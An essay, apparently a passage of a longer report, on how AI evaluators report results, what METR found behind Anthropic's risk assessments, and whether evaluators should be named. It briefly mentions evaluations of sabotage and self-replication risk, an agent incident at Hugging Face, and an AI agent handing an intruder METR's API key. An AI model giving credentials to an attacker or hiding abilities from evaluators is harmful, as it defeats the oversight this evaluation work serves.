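Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a hacking task. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A publisher could honestly report either figure, and a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell a weak model given ten attempts from a strong one given a single attempt.

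A publisher could also count the task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least six of the ten attempts, which would bring the figure below 1%. The right rule depends on what the result will be used for. The 89% figure is more useful for security, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A company that wants a model to do its accounts needs it to succeed nearly every time.

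If a test has many tasks, the number of attempts isn't enough either. Suppose a model averages 20% over a hundred tasks with one attempt at each. Ten attempts at each will raise its score to about 89% if its chance is 20% on every task, but will leave it at 20% if it always solves the same twenty tasks and never solves the others. Real models fall somewhere in between, so readers need the results for each task to convert between one-attempt and ten-attempt scores.

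### The details that readers need

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES) is a network of government AI institutes whose members are nine countries and the EU. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The network warns that the number of attempts affects scores, and it tells evaluators to record the model version, the settings and the exact version of their code. Canada wrote the network's companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* Its minimum list of what to publish includes any potential conflict of interest.

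| Detail | What can go wrong if readers don't have it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | Two providers may serve the same model with different abilities |
| Elicitation, including prompts, attempts and budget | A low score may come from a poor prompt |
| Tools and safeguards | A model that refused to answer may look like one that didn't know |
| Sample questions | Readers can't tell whether the test needs planning or only memory |
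| Scoring method | An AI grader may pass answers that an expert would fail |
| Human baseline | Readers can't tell whether 60% is better or worse than an expert would do |
| Uncertainty | A small lead over another model may be luck |

The Canadian post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Readers could compare the two models more precisely if the evaluator published which questions each one got right, because they could then look only at the questions where the models differed. But a confidence interval accounts only for luck in the choice of questions, not for the possibility that the questions measure the wrong thing.

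Elicitation is harder to report because evaluators usually try several prompts before settling on one. If they choose the prompt that scores best on the same questions they use for the reported result, the score will be too high, because they have partly selected for luck. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final test. In tests for dangerous abilities, trying too little is more worrying, because evaluators who give up after one clumsy prompt may declare a dangerous model safe. Readers therefore need to know how hard the evaluators tried.

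The network's guidance does not cover interpreting results, testing safeguards, or measuring whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These are much of what goes into a conclusion about risk. The guidance also tells evaluators to keep full logs but not to publish them. Toxicology laboratories archive their raw data too, but a regulator can demand to see it.

### Three model reports scored against STREAM

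The most detailed reporting standard so far, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society to write it. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and AI graders. A developer gets partial credit for meeting a criterion's stated minimum and full credit for further detail. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a bad test thoroughly.

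Most of the criteria resemble the details in the table above, but the last group is more unusual because it covers the judgement that follows the test. Developers should state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote this down beforehand. They should also say how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement. These disclosures would reveal more about how a developer reached its conclusion than a list of staff would.

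In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled the differences. They sent their scores to the companies for comment.

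Of the 23 criteria Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one, but no single report came close to meeting 16. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 on another test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, and so weren't trying to meet it. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that disclosed a lot, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

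One of their examples shows how a small choice of method can hide an improvement. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so OpenAI can't be accused of concealment. But few readers would have guessed that the format mattered so much.

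Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This result is much more alarming than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the test.

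Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to plan a difficult step or recall a fact from a textbook. With so few questions, a score of 60% would also have had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They all lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what would have disproved their conclusions. Developers may have improved since 2025, and outsiders can sometimes make good use of the newer reports, as the Simula team did when it compared Anthropic's system cards. This kind of check works only if a company keeps reporting comparable tests.

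### A hundred thousand results, mostly unchecked

Gaps in reporting also occur outside weapons tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the settings. The typical benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items they looked for.

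When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic details and developers none. These figures partly reflect the researchers' use of existing databases, where a missing detail may only mean that nobody had copied it from the original report. Most of the benchmarks also have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Some of these organisations may have made mistakes, but others may have used different prompts or different parts of the same benchmark. The researchers give the example of a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH", which was actually for one part of a smaller benchmark called MATH-500.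 Without such details, a reader who gets a different score can't tell whether the cause is a mistake or a difference in method.

Repeating a test costs money and requires access to the same model, so publishing the full details doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. A good report at least lets readers find out why two results disagree.

### What publishers have good reason to withhold

A complete account of some tests would help a criminal. If evaluators ask a model how to make a nerve agent, the questions and answers may be a useful guide to making one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving out the dangerous details, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. AAIMES Network suggests describing how evaluators wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators who find a way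 around a model's safeguards can give the method to the developer and to governments without publishing it.

Publishing test questions can also ruin a test, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well by remembering the answers. Evaluators can publish some questions and keep the rest secret. If a model does much better on the published ones, it was probably trained on them. The Canadian post favours withholding a large proportion, because a developer could train a model on imitations of the published ones. Reed and colleagues point out that a single sample question would still tell readers a good deal. Secrecy works only if the developer doesn't have the questions either, which is why OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems caused suspicion.

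Trade secrets are the hardest of these to work around. A report can replace a dangerous test question with an invented one, but if the finding is how fast a company is improving its training methods, replacing the secret figure would remove the finding. The Canadian post distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer, so a government could see what competitors can't. However, its examples of what to withhold are dangerous data, attack methods and test questions. They don't include commercial secrets, which a company may not want to share with a government.

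### What METR found behind Anthropic's conclusions

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders miss when they have only the public report. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including, according to METR's updated review, the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants. In its original review, METR reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

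The mistake in one answer probably didn't change the conclusion, but an ordinary reader had little chance of spotting it. METR's larger objections were that the survey's sample was too small, its questions were badly framed and its answer choices were too coarse. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues might disagree. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. That objection looks stronger now that METR believes Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

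METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. This included its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Readers of a one-line endorsement would not have learned that Anthropic's evidence was insufficient, even if METR's best-known scientist had signed it.

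The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed more subtly. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but most people would have assumed a lower number.

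In November METR published its own assessment of Anthropic without most of the key evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. According to Mowshowitz, METR had seen data on how Anthropic trains its models, how its unreleased models perform, and forecasts for a future model. Readers can't see METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks that might slow progress again. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

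Outside readers can check results using the evidence that was not redacted. METR used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that older Anthropic models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. A sceptical reader can choose the lower figure and explain why, but nobody outside can assess the redacted evidence in this way.

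### Who can cut what?

Companies have held different powers over METR's reports.

| METR's report in 2026 | What the company could do | What it did, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions that depended on non-public information | The review changed no conclusions |
| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
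| Risks from automated research, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Research acceleration, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

A company's veto over publication may mislead readers more than a redaction does, because they may never learn that a critical review existed. If a company vetoes only the reviews it dislikes, the published ones will be more favorable than the full set. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a veto in October and disclosed it, so readers can allow for that possibility.

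The November terms were better for readers because they gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also listed, in the longer report, important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Anthropic redacted nothing under the broad October terms but a great deal under the November ones. This is probably because the October reviewers had read only Anthropic's own report, while the November team had spent eleven weeks with its internal data. An evaluator with more access will usually know more that it can't publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed limits on redaction might not have changed much either, since they would still allow redactions that protect intellectual property.

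A company can also avoid redactions by showing evaluators less. For instance, OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside assessors give them less than employee-level access, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Readers can tell when a passage has been redacted but not when a document was withheld from the evaluator, so a report with no redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with many.

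METR can publish far more when it tests publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include sections on their methods and robustness checks, and appendices on how they estimated task difficulty. But Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. METR might have reached a less accurate conclusion if it had used only evidence that everyone could check.

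An intermediate option is to let an outsider check the redactions. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025. It did much the same for the report on Claude Opus 4.6, whose public version lacked five passages that METR had read (METR, 2026). Readers couldn't see those passages, but METR could judge whether removing them had distorted the report.

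### Can an expert stand in for the evidence?

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in September that readers shouldn't have to accept a trusted person's word in place of evidence. She accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, because a good report lets them form their own view.

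She thinks publishing the evidence would have three benefits. AI companies could learn how others manage the risk of losing control of AI in enough detail to try the same methods. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help write safety standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Cotra doesn't claim that her own work fully met this standard. When she helped investigate the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the team published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could, but that was not true of METR's November assessment.

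A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information is commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She broadly accepts METR's conclusions and concedes that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. She calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

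Preventing other developers from speeding up is a safety reason for redaction as well as a commercial one, at least for people who think AI is already advancing too fast. Companies might also refuse access if evaluators could publish whatever they found. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence and Anthropic fears that they will, but the two may be thinking of different evidence. Anthropic could publish methods for detecting misbehavior in models, which could make every company safer, and keep secret its methods for training models more cheaply, which could help every company develop AI faster. Unfortunately, METR was assessing how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating, so much of its best evidence was probably the kind that could speed up competitors.

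Anthropic's argument is also much stronger against publication than against showing a few people the evidence in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, made this point when he replied on the same day, 4 December. In his letter, which has the same title, he asks for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but White's letter doesn't explain why a confidential copy would be too risky. Mowshowitz similarly wants the US Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

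A named expert would be a poor substitute for any of this. If the report had identified the person who led the analysis, readers could have questioned her, but she could not have discussed the redacted evidence. Her reputation also would not settle how to interpret data that puzzled researchers at both METR and Anthropic. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for, but it isn't a reason to believe the figure is 2 rather than 1.4.

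An evaluator who can't publish its evidence could still publish a prediction based on it. STREAM already asks developers to forecast how their models will perform in the near future. METR could likewise state what scores it expects Anthropic's next public models to reach, and by what date, if the acceleration is real. Readers would have to wait for the results, and one correct forecast could be luck, but after several they could judge how well METR uses secret evidence without seeing it.

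## What can happen to evaluators whose names are public?

If METR had named whoever led its analysis of Anthropic's research, readers could have asked her questions, but so could lawyers, politicians and strangers with a grudge. Experts in other fields have faced death threats, subpoenas and lawsuits after their names became public. People have also threatened and allegedly spied on the staff of technology companies. But no public account from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe harm to an AI evaluator that began with a name on an evaluation report, so any estimate of the risk has to be based on what happened to people in somewhat different positions.

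### Threats and violence

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists from 20 countries who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse*, by the journalist who researched the subject for *Nature*, reports that more than a fifth had received threats of physical or sexual violence. About 15% had received death threats, and six respondents (2%) had been physically assaulted. Strangers also posted scientists' personal details online and complained to their employers. Many scientists became reluctant to speak in public.

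The BBC's *Covid* points out that respondents chose whether to take part, and people with a bad experience had more reason to answer. The scientists described threats that followed media appearances. The survey had no comparison group of people who had published papers on COVID-19 but never given an interview. An evaluator whose name only appears at the top of a METR report would have more in common with those people.

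Hostility to AI companies turned violent in April 2026. Attackers struck the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). AP's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that the man accused of throwing the firebomb had written about AI's danger to humanity, and that the authorities say he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Altman was already well known, so the attacks are weak evidence about the risks of naming evaluators in reports.

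Less famous staff have received threats too. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes several times when police in San Francisco responded to threats against employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Some of the people who made the threats had applied for jobs at the companies. Liferaft, which monitors the internet for companies' security teams, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February.

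That increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. Threats also vary in seriousness. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) is about a man who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers annoyed him. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic now routinely tells police about threats, so official counts could rise even if the number of threats didn't.

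The reported threats concern executives, companies and their staff in general, and none clearly began with an evaluation report. An evaluator could still become a target, because calling the risk low might infuriate someone who believes that AI will kill everyone, and calling it high might infuriate someone who thinks the danger is a hoax.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, publishes the names of its panel members. After IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, lawyers put pressure on the whole panel. Every US-based member and their institution received requests for documents under freedom-of-information or open-records laws, according to IARC (2018). Many also received broad subpoenas from Monsanto's lawyers. Le Monde found that the members from outside the US all received the same letter from Monsanto's law firm. IARC (2017)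 adds that lawyers questioned some of the experts under oath, and that other people made false statements about them.

The panel had reached its conclusion jointly, but that did not protect any of its members. However, most expert panels never attract this much attention. Glyphosate was worth a great deal of money, and Monsanto was facing lawsuits over it.

Some of the demands may have served a fair purpose. Reuters' *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents* describes a request from a conservative advocacy group that wanted to know how IARC reviews evidence and deals with the EPA. IARC had asked its experts not to release their drafts. A critic who suspects bias will naturally ask for such documents, but a scientist may still spend weeks answering such requests.

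Publishing under an organisation's name would give evaluators limited protection. AISI is part of a British government department, so anyone can ask for its documents under freedom-of-information law, though it can refuse for certain reasons. METR is a private nonprofit, but American lawyers can subpoena its documents in a lawsuit and could learn from them who did the work.

Critics of other people's research have also had to defend themselves in court. After the three professors behind the blog Data Colada published evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School, she sued them and Harvard for $25 million. She denies falsifying data. The professors waited nine months for their first day in court (Leif, Joe and Uri, 2024, *Our (First?) Day In Court*). A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024 (Byrne, 2024, *Judge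 Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*), but later refused to make Gino pay the professors' legal costs (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*). Supporters had given more than $378,000 towards the professors' defence.

The professors won, but an evaluator without well-known supporters might struggle to pay for a similar legal defense. That risk gave the researchers who found most of the evidence for Data Colada's 2021 post on the car insurance study a sensible reason to stay anonymous.

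The maker of Splenda, a sucralose sweetener, has also sued a scientist, Susan Schiffman, for defamation over what she said about the product. Retraction Watch describes the case in *Judge dismisses Splenda lawsuit, says courts wrong place for research debate*. Schiffman's 2023 laboratory study suggested that a compound related to sucralose damages DNA. A university inquiry found that she should have reported some negative results but had not committed misconduct. The judge dismissed both the company's claim and Schiffman's claim against it, and warned that letting the case continue would make a sensible scientist "question whether to conduct such research at all". The company plans to appeal.

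Schiffman's paper did not mention Splenda. The company objected mainly to her interviews and a press release, so her byline alone might never have led to a lawsuit. An AI evaluator who signs a cautious report and then calls the model dangerous on television would take a similar risk.

Publishing the evidence can reduce that risk. American law generally protects an opinion if the speaker discloses the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge the opinion for themselves. An evaluator whose evidence is secret has less of this protection, though a company would look foolish if it sued over a text it had already reviewed and redacted.

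### Political retaliation

Politicians can hurt researchers without proving anything in court. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied how false information spreads on social media, including during American elections. AFP (2024) reported that Republicans accused it and similar groups of helping the government censor conservatives, which the researchers denied. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the Washington Post's finding that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars. Students and scholars said online attacks had worn them down.

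By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory's eight-person team was breaking up. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that its founding director had left, Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research director, Renée DiResta, and other staff had been advised to look for jobs elsewhere. Stanford said the observatory's work would continue under new leadership. But Michigan Public (2024) reported that the observatory's election partnership with the University of Washington had announced it would not work on future elections.

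It is hard to know how much the researchers' names contributed. Politicians objected to the project, and would have found Stanford even if the reports had named only the university. The names probably mattered more to people looking for individuals to abuse online.

Monsanto's allies also pressured IARC as an institution. The Intercept (2019) reports that FTI, a consulting firm, drafted a letter for a Republican congressman, Robert Aderholt, to send to the National Institutes of Health, an American agency that funded IARC. The letter Aderholt sent used different wording but made many of the same demands. An organisation that depends on public money can suffer this kind of retaliation whether or not its reports name individual authors.

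News coverage from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include a comparable campaign against named government AI evaluators. In early 2025, journalists reported plans to cut many probationary employees at NIST, which then housed the US AI Safety Institute. Probationary status depends mostly on how recently someone joined, so leaving names off reports would not have saved anyone's job.

### Why civil services withhold junior officials' names

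Junior officials in countries such as Britain usually work anonymously, even when nobody is threatening them. Ministers decide policy and answer to Parliament for it, while officials advise them and carry out their decisions. An official must be able to serve the next government equally well, which is harder if the public associates her with the last one's most controversial policy. She may also give franker advice if it won't appear under her name in a newspaper. If critics attack her, she usually can't reply, because civil servants are not free to argue publicly about government policy.

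The British data protection regulator advises public bodies to consider an official's seniority, and whether the job involves dealing with the public, before they release the official's name under freedom-of-information law. A director who approved a programme should expect to be named, but a junior analyst who prepared a spreadsheet for it usually should not.

These reasons apply only partly to AISI. Its staff are civil servants, and a 25-year-old who ran some of the attempts on The Last Ones may have had no say in the report's conclusion. But whether Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps is a question of fact, not a minister's policy, so a scientist who answers it can still serve any government. Government scientists often sign their research. AISI's 2025 paper on RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can copy themselves, lists its authors, as did NIST's guide to random numbers.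 The case for anonymity is stronger when officials recommend what the government should do about a model.

### Losing a job or access

An AI company can find out who evaluated it without a byline, because it gave the evaluators their passes and accounts and probably met them. Leaving their names off the public report therefore does little to stop the company from refusing to work with them again.

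In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their views on safety had nothing to do with the firings. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers consider OpenAI's reasons pretexts. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

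METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), named all three investigators, but no resulting harm to any of them seems to have become public. Korbak, who did lose his job, was an employee of the company under investigation, not an investigator.

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked companies not to punish embedded evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, discovering something embarrassing or reaching an unflattering conclusion. Its requests for secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits were part of this broader demand.

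These protections would help against commercial retaliation, which is the most likely form. But someone would have to decide which methods count as "reasonable", and an angry company might dispute that decision. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection only from the company that hosts the evaluator, so it would not help someone targeted by a politician, a rival company or a stranger. The letter also calls for candid one-on-one conversations with company staff, but it doesn't ask for any protection for them. If Korbak's account is correct, they may need it more than the evaluators do.

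### Thieves and spies

METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems in an August post. In March, a researcher put an AI-written web application on a personal server, and a flaw in the code silently turned off the login. An attacker got in, asked an AI agent on the server for the key to METR's account with an AI company, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, although the company had been providing it free. METR did not notice sooner partly because its evaluations often produce strange patterns of use.

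In May, hackers probed METR's public services, tried logging in with passwords stolen elsewhere, and sent staff deceptive messages. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models. METR had also accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model output. It believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident, and has since hired a head of security.

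Anonymous bylines would not have prevented these attacks. METR suspects that the first attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. Names can make a deceptive message more convincing, but METR's website already lists its staff.

A more patient attacker could still learn something useful from a byline. METR keeps most of its staff from seeing its most sensitive material, such as details of how companies train their models. If a report uses such material and names three authors, a spy can guess who had access to it. This risk is a better reason to withhold names than the general danger of hackers, and it applies mainly to reports based on secret evidence.

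Foreign governments take an interest in technology companies' employees. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian, with acting for Moscow and stalking staff of a company that reporters understand to be Palantir. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, describes alleged dossiers on employees and their families, photographs of laptop screens in cafés near the company's offices, and a pursuit of a woman for almost 30 miles that ended when she found a police car. Prosecutors say the motive was the company's help for Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). Someone who watches people's laptops near an office can identify employees without a list of authors.

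Other alleged spies work inside AI companies, where they can learn who works on what without published names. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recorder in a meeting room. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which colleagues were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might put pressure on its staff.

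### What anonymity costs the staff

When an evaluator who has worked only under organisational bylines applies for another job, her manager can write a reference, but a stranger reading her CV can't verify that she designed METR's best test. Going unnamed may hurt foreign staff more, because American visas for people of "extraordinary ability" count authorship of scholarly articles as evidence, and an applicant can't easily claim a report that doesn't mention her. It hurts senior people less, because they give the press interviews and already have a reputation.

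Anonymity can also conceal pressure from managers. Suppose an analyst concludes that a model poses a moderate risk, and her manager changes this to "low" the night before release. If her name is due to appear on the report, she can threaten to remove it, and colleagues in the field may notice if it is missing. She can't do this if the report names only the organisation. She can still resign or complain internally, but both are harder on her and less informative to readers.

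Anonymity also makes public dissent harder. If one of the METR staff who disagreed with the central estimate of Anthropic's progress wanted to explain why, she would first have to reveal that she had worked on the assessment, which her employer might regard as a breach of confidence. A named author could publish her reasons if she left out Anthropic's secrets.

Anonymity can also be useful to people who aren't vulnerable. In emails quoted by Le Monde, a scientist who had observed the glyphosate panel's meeting asked Monsanto not to mention him in anything from its public relations staff, but offered to help it write statements. Leaving his name out of those statements would have spared him embarrassment, but readers would have wanted to know that he had helped.

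### How much risk does a byline add?

The relevant risk is the additional risk an evaluator faces from having her name on a report. Many evaluators already appear on public staff pages, and some from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the forum's letter by name. For people like them, another byline probably adds little risk.

A byline adds some risk even when a staff page already lists the evaluators, because it shows an angry reader which few of the dozens of staff were behind the conclusion he objects to. The European Food Safety Authority's experts were in a similar position, but the EU's highest court decided that a general fear of criticism was not enough to justify hiding who had made which comment. The added risk matters most for a junior evaluator with no public profile, or someone who has handled secret or dangerous material.

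The absence of known cases of serious harm is mildly reassuring. Suppose 200 people had signed AI evaluation reports and none had been seriously harmed for it. The true rate of harm could still be 1.5%, because at that rate a group of 200 would have about a 5% chance of having no cases. Nobody seems to have counted the signers, and some people who are threatened keep quiet about it.

Even with better records, researchers could not soon tell whether a byline raises the risk of threats. If 1% of evaluators received a serious threat each year without a byline and 1.2% with one, researchers would need more than 40,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. AI evaluation is far too small a field for that. Publishers will have to judge each person and report individually, and evaluators who have already received threats know more about their own danger than they could learn from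 an average.

In doubtful cases, it is safer to withhold an evaluator's name at first. The organisation can add it a year later if nothing has happened, but can't remove it from copies people have already saved. The consequences of being named can be hard to foresee. When IARC's experts agreed to assess glyphosate, they could not have known how many lawyers would later seek their emails.

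## Which arrangements give accountability without naming everyone?

An evaluator who has received threats can stay off the byline while a colleague answers for the report. Publishers have at least seven ways to arrange this. A good arrangement lets outsiders question someone and somebody check the evaluators for conflicts of interest. It also makes a person who controlled the work responsible for it, keeps vulnerable staff safe, and is hard to cheat. None of the seven meets all these criteria.

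| Arrangement | Who answers questions in public | Who can check interests | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor statement with opt-out | Most of the team | The public, for named staff | Weak in a small team |
| One named lead | The lead | The public for the lead, the employer for the rest | Good for everyone but the lead |
| Senior officer's sign-off | The officer | The public for the officer, the employer for the rest | Good |
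| Names and interests held by a regulator or accreditor | The organisation | The regulator or accreditor | Good unless the file leaks |
| Interests published in aggregate | The organisation | The employer; the public sees only totals | Good if the group is large |
| Naming after a delay | The organisation, then the team | The public, once the names appear | Good until the delay ends |
| Organisational byline with review, corrections and dissent | The organisation and its reviewer | The reviewer, if the publisher shares the declarations | Good, though dissenters may be recognisable |

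### Naming most of the team, or one person

A contributor statement with an opt-out lists who did what, but lets anyone with a good reason appear as a role, such as "network engineer". The opt-out should cover only the name. If it also covered interests, someone with shares to hide would have the most reason to use it. In a small team, the unnamed person may still be easy to identify. If a report names six people and the evaluator's website lists seven cyber specialists, readers can work out who the seventh is.

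Staff should decide whether to opt out of being named before anyone knows the results. Otherwise readers may take a missing name as a sign of disagreement, and a nervous evaluator could withdraw their name because the conclusion was unpopular. Later threats would justify an exception.

Naming one person as lead protects the other contributors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. Their paper does something similar, since Brundage is the only one of its 48 authors who necessarily endorses every claim.

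An organisation could cheat by appointing a lead in name only. Brundage and colleagues imagine one who signs for a subcontractor that did all the real work, perhaps because conflicts of interest disqualified the subcontractor's staff from leading. They think a signature would help and cite evidence from financial auditing, although studies of named audit partners have produced conflicting results on whether naming improves the work.

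A lead can also become a scapegoat if a director lowers her risk rating but leaves her name on the report. To prevent this, she needs the power to approve the evaluation plan before testing begins, as a toxicology study director does before an experiment. She also needs access to all the logs and the right to refuse to sign, and the publisher should have to disclose any refusal. The report should state which decisions she did not control, such as the developer's redactions.

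A senior officer controls budgets and release dates, and is usually already well known. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. These commitments are voluntary, and the executives did not put their names to any test result.

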